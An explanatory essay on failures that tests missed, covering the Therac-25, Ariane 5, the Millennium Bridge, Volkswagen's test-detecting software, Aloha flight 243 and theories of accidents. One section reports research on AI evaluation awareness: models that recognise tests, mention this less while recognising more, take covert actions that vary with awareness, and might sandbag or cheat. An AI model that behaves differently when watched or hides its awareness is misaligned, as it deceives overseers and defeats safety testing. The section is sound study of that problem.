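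The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had earlier built the Therac-20 with a French company. The Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if the equipment was not in place. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. It adapted the software from its older machines and borrowed some routines from the Therac-20.

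At a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, the Therac-25 treated more than 500 patients in two years without a serious accident. Over that time the operator became a fast typist. On 21 March 1986 she typed "x" for X-rays by habit, moved the cursor up to change it to "e" for electrons, and quickly returned to the bottom of the screen. The machine displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a dose of 6 units out of 202. It often paused for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed. But the patient had already received a huge dose, which had overwhelmed the sensors. He was getting up to find help when her keypress turned the beam on again.

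When the operator first reached the bottom of the screen, one part of the software treated the prescription as complete and began setting the magnets that steered the beam. This took about eight seconds, but the software checked for changes only during the first stage. If she made a correction and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds, that part did not detect it and kept the settings for X-rays. Another part, running at the same time, detected the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. Nothing checked that the two settings matched. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on the timing of tasks that run at once.

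The same operator had the same accident three weeks later. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked with her until they could reproduce the error, and found that it depended on the speed of editing. He had to practise before he could type fast enough. An AECL engineer could not produce the error until Hager told him to hurry.

The sixth overdose, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. While the machine was being set up, the software added one to a counter on every pass through a routine, and it checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could hold only numbers up to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The software then skipped the check, and the operator pressed a button at exactly that moment.

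An ordinary treatment delivers about 200 rads. The doses below are estimates, because the machine behaved differently at different hospitals when physicists simulated the faults.

| Accident | Estimated dose (rads) | Cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Unknown | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Unknown, perhaps the counter | Severe hip injury, then death from cancer |
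| Yakima, December 1985 | Unknown | Unknown | Minor disability |
| Tyler, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Fast editing | Died of the overdose |
| Tyler, April 1986 | Up to 25,000 | Fast editing | Died of the overdose |
| Yakima, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Counter | Died of complications |

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, looked for the editing fault in his Therac-20. Fuses on that machine blew as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it, and then not for months. Borger found that some of the students' unusual corrections set off the same fault. The Therac-20's circuits had cut off the beam each time. The blown fuses had been a sign of the fault since the centre bought the machine, but they looked like an electrical problem.

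### How the maker used its clean record

AECL's 1983 safety analysis assumed that testing and use had reduced programming errors, and left out any that remained. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justification. The quality assurance manager later told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if nothing had gone wrong in that time, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of one failure every 900 hours, and that bound would hold only if those hours included fast editing.

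In June 1985 Tim Still, the physicist at the Marietta hospital, asked AECL whether the Therac-25 could fire an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him this was impossible. After the Hamilton accident, the company suspected a faulty switch on the turntable, though it could not reproduce the failure. It replaced the switch arrangement and claimed that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". Leveson and Turner quote the Yakima physicist as saying this claim was one reason the hospital did not believe its first patient had received an overdose. In February 1986, seven months after the Hamilton accident, AECL wrote to the hospital that the machine could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar ones.

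In September 1985, a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to check the turntable's position. AECL agreed to add one only after the sixth overdose, when U.S. and Canadian regulators had the company tell hospitals to stop routine treatment. AECL also added a circuit that cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did. An FDA official said he could not be certain that all the software errors were gone, but he was confident that the new protections would prevent another catastrophe.

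In the retrospective *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) argues that software is neither safe nor unsafe by itself, and that people still wrongly assume that long use in one machine makes it safe in another.

### Ariane 5

Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. It veered off course about 30 seconds after lift-off and broke up. The official inquiry's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to a unit that measured the rocket's position and movement. Ariane 5 carried two of these units, one active and one as a backup. Their design and software were almost the same as on Ariane 4, where they had worked well.

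The software calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which grew with the rocket's horizontal speed. It stored the number in 64 bits and then converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot be larger than 32,767, so any larger number caused an error. Ariane 4 gained horizontal speed too slowly for the number to reach the limit while this part of the software was running, but Ariane 5 gained it five times as fast.

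Engineers had known that such conversions could fail. They found seven variables at risk but protected only four, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and judged that the other three, including the horizontal bias, either had physical limits or had a large margin of safety. The inquiry found no evidence that anyone had checked this judgment against flight path data.

The calculation had no purpose during the flight. It helped align the unit on the launch pad, and Ariane 4's designers let it run for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that a crew could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Crews had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept the software the same on both rockets, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

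When the error occurred, the unit shut down, as its specification required. The designers had in mind random breakdowns, after which a healthy backup could take over. But the backup ran the same software and was measuring the same flight, so it had failed about 0.05 seconds before the active unit. This was a common-cause failure, and a third identical unit would not have helped. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles to correct an error that did not exist, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

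Nobody had tested the units on Ariane 5's flight path, though engineers could have done so on the ground by feeding a unit simulated acceleration signals while a moving table tilted it. The supplier had no reason to run this test because the project partners had agreed to leave the flight path out of the unit's specification. Simulations of the complete flight were a second chance to find the fault. The engineers originally planned to include the real units in these simulations, but in 1992 they decided to use a software model instead, because they considered the units fully qualified and doubted that artificial signals would be precise enough. Lions accepted these arguments as technically valid, but thought the engineers should have given up some precision to test the whole system. When investigators ran the original software with data from the actual flight, it failed in the same way.

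Another thousand successful flights of Ariane 4 would not have revealed the problem, since every one of them would have stayed below the limit.

### The Millennium Bridge

London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge across the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. According to Penn State's *Millennium Bridge Performance Issues*, as many as 100,000 people came that day, and up to 2,000 were on the bridge at once. The deck swayed sideways so much that people struggled to keep their balance, and the bridge closed two days later.

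Designers normally worried about the vertical force of footsteps. The sideways force is about a tenth as large, and they assumed that the sideways pushes of people walking out of step would roughly cancel out. Engineers at Arup, which had designed the bridge, measured the sideways force by having people walk on the bridge. Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge* reports that the average sideways force from each walker, *F*, increases in proportion to the sideways speed of the deck, *V*, so *F* = *kV*, where *k* is a constant.

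The bridge's own damping, the friction that makes any swaying die away, also grows with the speed of the deck, but in the opposite direction. For one pattern of swaying it equals 4π*cfM* times the speed, where *c* is the damping ratio (0 for none, 1 for just enough to prevent any back-and-forth movement), *f* is the number of sways per second and *M* is the mass that takes part. If *N* walkers are spread evenly along a span, they add a push of *Nk*/2 times the speed. The factor of a half is there because the deck barely moves near the ends. The two forces balance when the number of walkers is

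*N*ₗ = 8π*cfM* / *k*

*The London Millennium Footbridge* (Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2001), which covers the research and the repair, describes a critical number of walkers. Swaying dies away below this number and grows above it, because the walkers then put in more energy than the bridge can absorb. In a test on the northern span, the critical number was about 160 people, though the swaying did not always begin as soon as the engineers exceeded it.

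*Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* shows that damping falls in proportion to the number of walkers. With 80 people on that span, half the damping would be left and the bridge would seem steady, even if an engineer sent a thousand groups of that size across.

The critical number is proportional to the damping, so Arup added dampers, which work like the shock absorbers on a car. The original damping ratio was about 1%, and Arup aimed for 15% to 20%. By the formula, 15% would raise the critical number for the northern span to about 2,400 people, more than were on the whole bridge at its busiest on opening day.

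### Whether the walkers fell into step

In June 2000 Arup's Tony Fitzpatrick blamed the sway on a combination of people walking in step and the movement of the deck (*Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway*, Bridge design & Engineering, 2000). On this view, a slight sway leads people to match their steps to it, which increases the sway and draws in more people. *Lateral Pedestrian Excitation of Footbridges* models this idea mathematically and reports that its predictions closely match the tests on the bridge. The bridge became a standard example of how separate rhythms can synchronize.

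Four days after the opening, the physicist Brian Josephson wrote that the problem had little to do with walking in step and came from people trying to keep their balance, as when several people stand up at once in a small boat. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues developed this explanation in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (2021). When the deck moves under a walker, the walker's efforts to stay upright push it, on average, in the direction it is already going. The pushes of many people therefore add up even if their steps are unrelated. The critical number of walkers is again the bridge's own damping divided by the amount each walker cancels, so both explanations give a threshold of the same form.

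The explanations differ over which bridges are at risk. If walking in step is the cause, the danger should be greatest where a bridge sways at the rhythm of people's steps. Belykh and colleagues point to the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, which swayed in two patterns at once under a large crowd, neither of them at the average walking rhythm. They list about 30 bridges with similar sideways swaying, going back to a German footbridge in 1972, and found little evidence of people walking in step on any of them. The most thorough study estimated that 20% of the crowd walked in step. Videos of the Millennium Bridge's opening show people's heads and shoulders swaying together, but don't show whether their feet moved together too.

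Belykh and colleagues also simulated three models of walkers, including one with a strong tendency to fall into step. In all three, the swaying began when the walkers had cancelled the bridge's damping, and any walkers who fell into step did so as a result. Their explanation fits the field evidence better, though the simulations depend on their assumptions about how people walk. Walking in step could still make the swaying worse once it has started.

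### Six kinds of trigger

The triggers in the cases so far fall into six kinds:

| Trigger | Example | What a test needed to include |
|---|---|---|
| Lost protection | The Therac-25 without the old interlocks | The software without help from other safety devices |
| New environment | Ariane 4's software on Ariane 5 | The new flight path |
| Greater scale | The Millennium Bridge on opening day | A crowd as large as the real one |
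| Faster or more skilled use | The operator at Tyler | People with long practice |
| Simultaneous behaviour | Borrowers defaulting together when house prices fell | A fall in prices across the whole country |
| An opponent | Attackers using Heartbleed | Messages designed to do harm |

A failure may need more than one trigger. The deaths at Tyler required both the loss of the interlocks and an operator who could type quickly. The kinds of trigger also overlap, and the dispute over the Millennium Bridge is partly about which kind applies. If walking in step caused the swaying, the trigger was simultaneous behaviour as well as scale, but if Belykh and colleagues are right, a large enough crowd was sufficient.

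Greater scale can also either reveal an existing risk or change how a system behaves. The risk to each infant from RotaShield stayed the same as more infants received it, so a larger trial would have found the harm earlier. On the Millennium Bridge, each additional walker changed the bridge's behavior for everyone on it, so repeated tests with a small crowd could not substitute for a test with a large one.

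## Volkswagen's diesel cars and other subjects that respond to being tested

Some subjects behave differently because they are being tested, unlike a bridge, which sways the same way whether or not engineers are measuring it. A longer or larger test of the same kind does not solve this problem. Engineers programmed Volkswagen's diesel cars to behave differently during tests. People do it when honesty is dangerous, and some AI models can now often tell when they are being tested.

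### How the software recognised a test

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The United States required manufacturers to meet much stricter NOx limits by the 2007 model year. In a statement of facts agreed with the Justice Department in 2017, Volkswagen admitted that its managers had realised around 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that both met the new limits and attracted enough American buyers. Engineers working under them instead wrote software to pass the emissions tests.

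In the official test, a technician drives the car through a published pattern of speeds on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. The pattern is the same for every manufacturer, which makes the test fair but easy to recognise. According to the University of Waterloo, which teaches the case to engineering students, the software checked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. On rollers, nobody needs to turn the steering wheel, and the speed follows the published pattern for a known length of time. Air pressure falls with altitude, so it stays almost constant in a laboratory but changes on a hilly road.

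When these signs pointed to a test, the software ran the emission controls at full capacity, which somewhat reduced fuel economy and performance. Otherwise it cut them back. In the larger 3-litre engines, which Audi developed, the controls sprayed a urea solution into the exhaust to remove NOx. Because the cars used less of it on the road, Audi could fit a smaller tank, leave more trunk space and let owners drive further between services.

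In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and Volkswagen engineers suspected that the test-detection software was staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed it so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test, and they used the angle of the steering wheel to make the detection more reliable. Volkswagen put the new version into older cars during maintenance and told owners and regulators that the update was an improvement.

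People at Volkswagen therefore knew about the cheating that the testers missed. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues that the function was "pure" cycle-beating and that they absolutely could not use it in the American cars. Other engineers objected that autumn. The head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand listened to their objections, then told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012 engineers explained the software to two supervisors, who told them to destroy the document they had used to explain it.

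### How the road tests exposed it

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid West Virginia University to measure the emissions of diesel cars on American roads. The award was about $69,000, roughly a third of what the university's team had proposed, according to Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them over five routes in California. California's regulator, the Air Resources Board, also tested two of the cars on its rollers.

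| Car | NOx on the road, compared with the limit | NOx on the rollers |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a NOx trap | 15 to 35 times | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen with urea injection | 5 to 20 times | Just over a third of the limit |
| Another maker's car with urea injection | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on a hilly route | Not tested |

The road tests began with warm engines, which usually emit less NOx than cold ones, so the road results should, if anything, have been better than the laboratory results. None of the cars showed a fault code. The third car's results also made it unlikely that the equipment, or road driving in general, explained the difference. Thompson and colleagues cautioned that three cars were too few to support conclusions about diesels as a whole. But the two Volkswagens had each passed one test and failed another by a wide margin, which was enough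 to show that something was wrong with them.

The measurements did not reveal the cause. For more than a year, the Air Resources Board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked Volkswagen increasingly detailed questions and ran tests of their own. Volkswagen blamed driving patterns and technical problems, and offered repairs that did not address the cause. In March 2015 Audi told the board that its 3-litre cars did not have the same problem, and the next day the board approved the new models, which did contain cheating software.

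Regulators finally got an explanation by threatening not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed his superiors' instructions and told the board that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the rollers. The company formally admitted the cheating on 3 September, and the EPA made it public two weeks later. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the standard. The software was in about 585,000 Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche cars sold in the United States, and Volkswagen said about 11 million of its cars worldwide were affected.

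If regulators had put all 585,000 American cars on the rollers and every one had passed, they could have used the rule of three to put the failure rate below 1 in 195,000, but only for cars on rollers. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues blame the standard form of the tests and regulators' reliance on measuring tailpipe emissions without examining the software. One of them, Kirill Levchenko, said in a UC San Diego news release, "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore."

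### People who hide what they think

Governments that punish dissent also struggle to learn what their citizens think. *Now out of Never* (1991), by the economist Timur Kuran, explains why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised everyone, including the people who took part. It distinguishes a person's private preference, which is what they really want, from the public preference they express. In a dictatorship, many people who dislike the government pretend to support it, so each of them underestimates how many others feel the same way.

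In Kuran's model, joining the opposition becomes safer as more people join. Keeping quiet has a cost too, because it is unpleasant to live a lie. Each person therefore has a threshold, the number of people who must already be protesting before they will join. Suppose a country has ten citizens with these thresholds:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10

The first person protests whatever anyone else does. Everyone else is waiting for at least two protesters, so the first person protests alone and the government looks secure. Now suppose the police mistreat the second person's brother, and the second person's threshold drops from 2 to 1. The second person joins, which makes two protesters, enough for the third person to join, and three is enough for the fourth. The protest grows until nine of the ten people are in the street. Only the last person, who would need ten others, stays at home.

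The effect depends heavily on whose threshold changes. If the ninth person's threshold had dropped from 8 to 3, a much larger change, nothing would have happened. The number of protesters is also a poor guide to how close a country is to revolt. If the other nine people all had a threshold of 2, there would still be only one protester, but lowering any one of those nine thresholds to 1 would bring out everybody.

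East Germany fits the model well. In May 1989 the government announced that almost 99% of voters had supported its candidates in local elections. That September, thousands of East Germans fled through Hungary after it opened its border with Austria. A few thousand others began to march in Leipzig on Monday evenings. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched there and the security forces did not shoot, so joining seemed much safer. Within a month the crowds had reached several hundred thousand, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. When pollsters asked East Germans a few months later whether they had expected a peaceful revolution, about three-quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise.

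The model is better at explaining surprises than at predicting revolutions, because nobody can observe people's thresholds in advance. Kuran (1989) noted that neither the CIA nor the KGB had expected the Shah of Iran to fall in 1979, and that his fall surprised even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution. Much of what happened in 1989 also had a visible cause that affected everybody at once. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had made it clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the East European governments.

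East Germany's secret police had informers everywhere, but fear of informers was one reason people hid their opinions. Researchers in Leipzig gave young people confidential questionnaires and found loyalty to the state falling sharply in the late 1980s, results that the authorities kept secret. Confidentiality removed a reason to hide opinions, much as testing the Volkswagens on the road removed the laboratory conditions that triggered their cleaner mode.

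### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect a test, but a language model can recognize one without such instructions because its training text includes descriptions of how people test AI, and test questions often look artificial.

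Researchers have three ways to measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. They can ask the model whether a conversation was a test, search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it works.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) used the first method in *EvalDetectBench*, working with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a practical purpose or to measure performance. They scored each model on how reliably it rated tests as more test-like than real conversations, with 0.5 equal to guessing and 1 perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and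 Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

Part of that score may come from something other than recognising tests. Every model rated real conversations written by Claude, Anthropic's model, as more real than those written by other companies' models. The identity of the model that wrote a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings, when it should have accounted for none. The choice of questions could also change a score by up to 0.08, more than the difference between many of the models. Li and colleagues consider the method an upper limit on what a model would notice for itself, provided that it answers honestly. Nobody has tested whether it does, and Volkswagen's answers to the regulators are a reason not to assume so.

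The second method produced a well-known result in a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. During one experimental training run, the rate at which a model's reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80% over training in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the document describing the new model and its tests.

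The mentions have since become less common in some newer models, which is not necessarily good news. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite AISI's tests of two successive Claude models, which Anthropic published in a system card:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
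| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Someone who looked only at the second row would conclude that awareness had fallen by about four-fifths, but in the first row it nearly quadrupled. The newer model may recognise tests without mentioning it, or it may notice them only when a question raises the possibility. These figures cannot show which explanation is right.

The third method might settle this, because it does not depend on what the model writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in each of the six models tested, a simple statistical classifier could use the activations to separate test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. The two groups of prompts therefore look different inside the model, but this does not show that the model treated any particular prompt as a test.

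To check individual cases against a known answer, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on 164,470 invented documents about a family of AI models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it to stop discussing tests in its reasoning. The model added the symbol to nearly all its answers on a well-known multiple-choice exam, but to only 15% of its answers in real conversations. None of the three families of existing methods they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's activations. The symbol is an imperfect label for what the model believes, since the model rarely used it on safety tests unless told that it was being tested, but the exams should have been an easy case.

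### Whether recognising a test changes what a model does

The Volkswagen software detected tests only so that it could act on that information, whereas a model might recognise a test and not act on it at all. Li and colleagues deliberately measured only the ability to recognise tests.

The OpenAI and Apollo study provides some of the best evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. Its tests looked for covert actions, such as a model hiding relevant information from the people it was working for. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from a model's reasoning, and rarer when they added such remarks. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a study in which changing a model's activations to make it more or less aware of tests shifted its behaviour, though the size and direction of the shift varied between models. Another study,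 of open models, found that adding or removing such remarks had small effects at most. Recognising a test therefore affects behaviour in some models, but we can't assume that it will in a new one.

How awareness of a test changes a model's behavior also depends on the test. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. On a test of ability, it might deliberately do poorly or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

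Even if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the error in the measured rate of misbehaviour may be small. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary situations and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 45.5% of tests, the measured rate will be about 5.5%, a little more than half the true rate. If it recognises 99% of them, the measured rate will be 0.1%, a hundredth of the true rate. As recognition improves, each further percentage point removes a larger share of the remaining evidence. This calculation assumes that the model never mistakes real use for a test. If it often does, it will also behave well in some real conversations, and the tests will be less misleading.

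## Failures nobody could have foreseen and warnings that were dismissed

Volkswagen's engineers knew what the emissions tests were missing. It is less clear what anyone knew about the Boeing 737 that broke open over Hawaii on 28 April 1988. Aloha Airlines flight 243 had just reached 24,000 feet when 18 feet of the cabin's roof and walls tore away. The rush of air swept a flight attendant to her death, and eight other people were seriously injured. The pilots landed on Maui with the front rows of passengers sitting in the open air.

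### How small cracks joined

Boeing had designed the skin to prevent this. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), by the sociologist John Downer, explains that strips called tear straps divided it into panels ten inches square. A tear that reached a strap was supposed to turn, so that a small flap of skin would open and let the air out safely. The design allowed for tears up to 40 inches long, the most that Boeing expected a broken engine blade to cause. In a test, Boeing drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as intended. Boeing also pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights it planned for and more than the 89,680 flights the Aloha aircraft had made, and found no major cracks.

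The weak points were the joints where one sheet of skin overlapped the next by about three inches. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, describes them in *Boeing 737-200*. Three rows of rivets held each joint on early 737s, but Boeing relied on glue to carry the load. The glue could pick up condensation or set too early, so in places it never stuck properly. Water got into the gaps and corroded the metal, which forced the sheets further apart, a process called disbonding. The rivets then had to carry the load. Stress concentrated at the sharp edges of their holes, and small cracks started at one hole after another.

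Suppose the holes are an inch apart and each has cracks too short for an inspector to notice. When the strip of metal between two holes breaks, the strips on either side must carry its load, and they may break too. A row of forty holes can become a 40-inch tear almost at once. A tear strap cannot stop the tear if the metal beyond the strap is already cracked, or if the strap itself has come unglued.

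Boeing's tests did not include these conditions. An engine blade makes one hole in sound metal. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the accident, wrote in its *Safety Recommendation* (1989) to the FAA that the fuselage Boeing pressurised had probably been glued well. The test fuselage also stood in a dry laboratory, while the Aloha aircraft had spent 19 years in salt air. Engineers would have learned very little about a badly glued fuselage by running more cycles on the same test fuselage.

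### What people knew before the accident

The NTSB did not think the accident was unforeseeable. Its report, *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, gives the probable cause as the airline's failure to detect the disbonding and cracks. It also blames Aloha's management and the FAA, and cites the lack of a complete repair from Boeing.

Airlines had reported corrosion in the joints since 1970, and Boeing stopped using the glue in 1972. In 1974 it warned airlines that flying for long with disbonded joints would cause fatigue cracks, although nobody had yet seen one in service. Aloha itself reported the first such crack ten years later. In August 1987 Boeing advised airlines to inspect all the joints. The FAA then required inspections of only the pair of joints that its data suggested was most likely to crack. An FAA employee later testified that the agency had also considered how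 much work the inspections would take.

The joint that failed on flight 243 was not one of that pair, but Aloha had already found a 7.5-inch crack in the same joint on another 737. In October 1987, Boeing's continued testing of a rear fuselage section produced the pattern of many small cracks. Around that time, Boeing reviewed Aloha's aircraft at the airline's request and found them in poor condition. It discussed its findings only with Aloha, and the FAA's inspector did not get to see them.

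Aloha also scheduled its major inspections by hours in the air, although metal fatigue in a cabin depends mainly on the number of flights, and its flights averaged only about 24 minutes. The airline divided each major inspection into 52 parts, so nobody saw the whole aircraft at once. One inspector had learned on the job from a colleague who had only two hours of formal training in finding hidden cracks. Pilots and mechanics had come to accept signs of corrosion as normal, much as NASA had accepted eroded O-rings. On the day of the accident, a passenger noticed a crack in the fuselage as she boarded but did not mention it.

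The Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident* reports the defense that Aloha had complied fully with FAA requirements and industry standards. But investigators found cracks in a joint that Aloha had inspected under the FAA's order, and the required method should have detected them.

Downer uses the accident as his main example of a failure that nobody could have foreseen. He is right about the design, because engineers had good reasons to believe that a tear in the skin would be small, obvious and harmless, so Boeing left the skin out of its special inspections for ageing aircraft. But inspectors could have looked for cracks without predicting how they would join. By 1987 Boeing had seen enough to recommend inspecting every joint, and the NTSB thought that doing so might have made the accident less likely.

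### Turner, Perrow and Downer

Until the late 1970s, most people left the causes of technological disasters to engineers. The British sociologist Barry Turner then studied a series of disasters and found that people had failed to act on warnings beforehand. One was the 1966 disaster in Aberfan, Wales, where a heap of mining waste slid onto a school and killed 144 people. Waste had slid down the same mountainside before, and local people had complained. Turner argued that disasters incubate, sometimes for years, while people overlook signs that contradict their beliefs. Such disasters are avoidable in principle, though Turner recognised that avoiding them can be hard in practice.

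Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some disasters have no warning signs. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A blocked filter leaked moisture, which shut off cooling water. Workers had left the backup valves closed, and a hanging tag hid the light that would have shown they were closed. Then a relief valve stuck open, and its indicator misled the operators. Each fault was ordinary, and a large plant always has many like them.

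Perrow thought accidents of this kind were inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that operators do not expect and cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, a fault spreads too quickly for anyone to intervene. If a plant has a billion possible coincidences, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening in a given year, it will have one a year on average. If the coincidences are independent, the chance of at least one in any year is about 63%. Perrow called such accidents normal because they are inevitable, but he did not think they were common, and he did not count *Challenger* among them.

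Leveson, Dulac and colleagues object in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that accident rates do not follow Perrow's classification of industries by complexity and coupling. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining, which he rated much lower, has historically been very dangerous. He admitted that he might have judged some industries partly by how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular. Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous, but point out that engineers can often design them out. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far enough apart that there is usually time to correct a mistake.

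Downer proposed a third explanation, the epistemic accident, which happens because engineers held a well-founded but false belief. Unlike the chain of faults at Three Mile Island, which might not recur in thousands of years, an epistemic accident is likely to happen again until somebody corrects the belief. If Aloha flight 243 had vanished into the sea, Downer argues, other 737s would have failed in the same way. Epistemic accidents are also more likely in highly innovative systems, and they teach engineers something new. Aloha changed what engineers believed about fatigue, whereas Three Mile Island taught them little about valves.

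Downer argues that such accidents must exist because any number of conditions might affect a test's result, and the people running it can reproduce only some of them. They choose which ones based on what they already believe. His *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2019) gives the example of a bacterium that a German company altered in the 1990s to turn plant waste into alcohol. American regulators' first tests used sterile soil. When researchers in Oregon put the bacterium in living soil with wheat, the wheat died within two weeks. How close the bacterium came to release is disputed, and the lead researcher withdrew her claim that the regulators had approved field trials.

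This argument shows that some accidents are epistemic, but not how many. Downer says that organisational faults cause many failures, perhaps most, and that any particular example of an epistemic accident will be open to challenge. He also expects people to use the idea to escape blame, and gives no simple rule for deciding when this is justified.

### Hindsight

Once people know how something ended, they tend to think the ending was easier to predict than it was, and accident investigators always know how it ended. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who had been told the outcome rated it as more likely than those who had not, even when he asked them to answer as if they hadn't been told.

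They also start from the disaster and work backwards, so they see the warning without the thousands of harmless reports that surrounded it. Suppose an organisation receives 10,000 anomaly reports a year, and one of them points to a coming disaster. A good reviewer has a 90% chance of flagging that report and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. That produces about 100 false alarms, so each flagged report has a less than 1% chance of being the real one, and a manager who dismisses it will almost always be right.

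But the organisation may be able to afford a hundred checks a year. A fairer question than whether the sign looks obvious now is whether people who did not know the outcome had enough reason to make a check, given what it would have cost. By that standard, the cases sort as follows:

| Case | Sign, and who had it | Clear enough to justify a check? | Check that would have settled it | Why nobody did it in time |
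|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Challenger* | O-ring damage, worst in the cold; Thiokol's engineers | Yes | Comparing all flights by temperature | They looked only at the damaged flights |
| *Columbia* | Foam strikes since 1981; NASA | Partly | Firing foam at a wing panel | Shuttles had survived every strike |
| Mortgage securities | Prices that the standard model could not fit; quants | Partly | Recalculating ratings with falling house prices | Fees and bonuses depended on the existing models |
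| Thalidomide | None before the birth defects | No | Tests on pregnant rabbits | Nobody expected this kind of harm |
| RotaShield | Five bowel blockages in trials; US officials | Partly | A trial of 60,000 infants | The sign was weak, so officials monitored the vaccine instead |
| Rofecoxib | Five times as many heart attacks as on naproxen; Merck and the FDA | Yes | A large placebo-controlled trial | Merck thought naproxen prevented heart attacks |
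| Leaded gasoline | Lead's known toxicity; Henderson and Hamilton | Partly | Comparing children with high and low exposure | Officials expected critics to prove harm |
| CFCs | None until the 1970s | No | Measuring how chlorine reacts with ozone | In 1930 nobody thought of the upper atmosphere |
| Hubble mirror | Two instruments that showed an error; Perkin-Elmer's staff | Yes | Remeasuring the lens spacing | Managers trusted the "certified" instrument |
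| Comet | None before the first crash near Italy | No | Strain gauges at the window corners | A test cabin had lasted 18,000 cycles |
| Mars Polar Lander | False touchdown signals in leg tests; engineers | Yes | Repeating the full test with correct wiring | The software was supposed to ignore the signals |
| Heartbleed and Log4Shell | None | No | Expert review of the code | Companies left it to volunteers |
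| Spectre and Meltdown | A paper from the early 1990s; researchers | Partly | Timing the processor's cache | The methods took years to develop |
| Therac-25 | Overdoses from June 1985; hospitals and AECL | Yes | An independent check of the turntable | AECL thought overdoses were impossible |
| Ariane 5 | Calculations known to be unprotected; engineers | Yes | Simulating the new flight path | The unit had worked on Ariane 4 |
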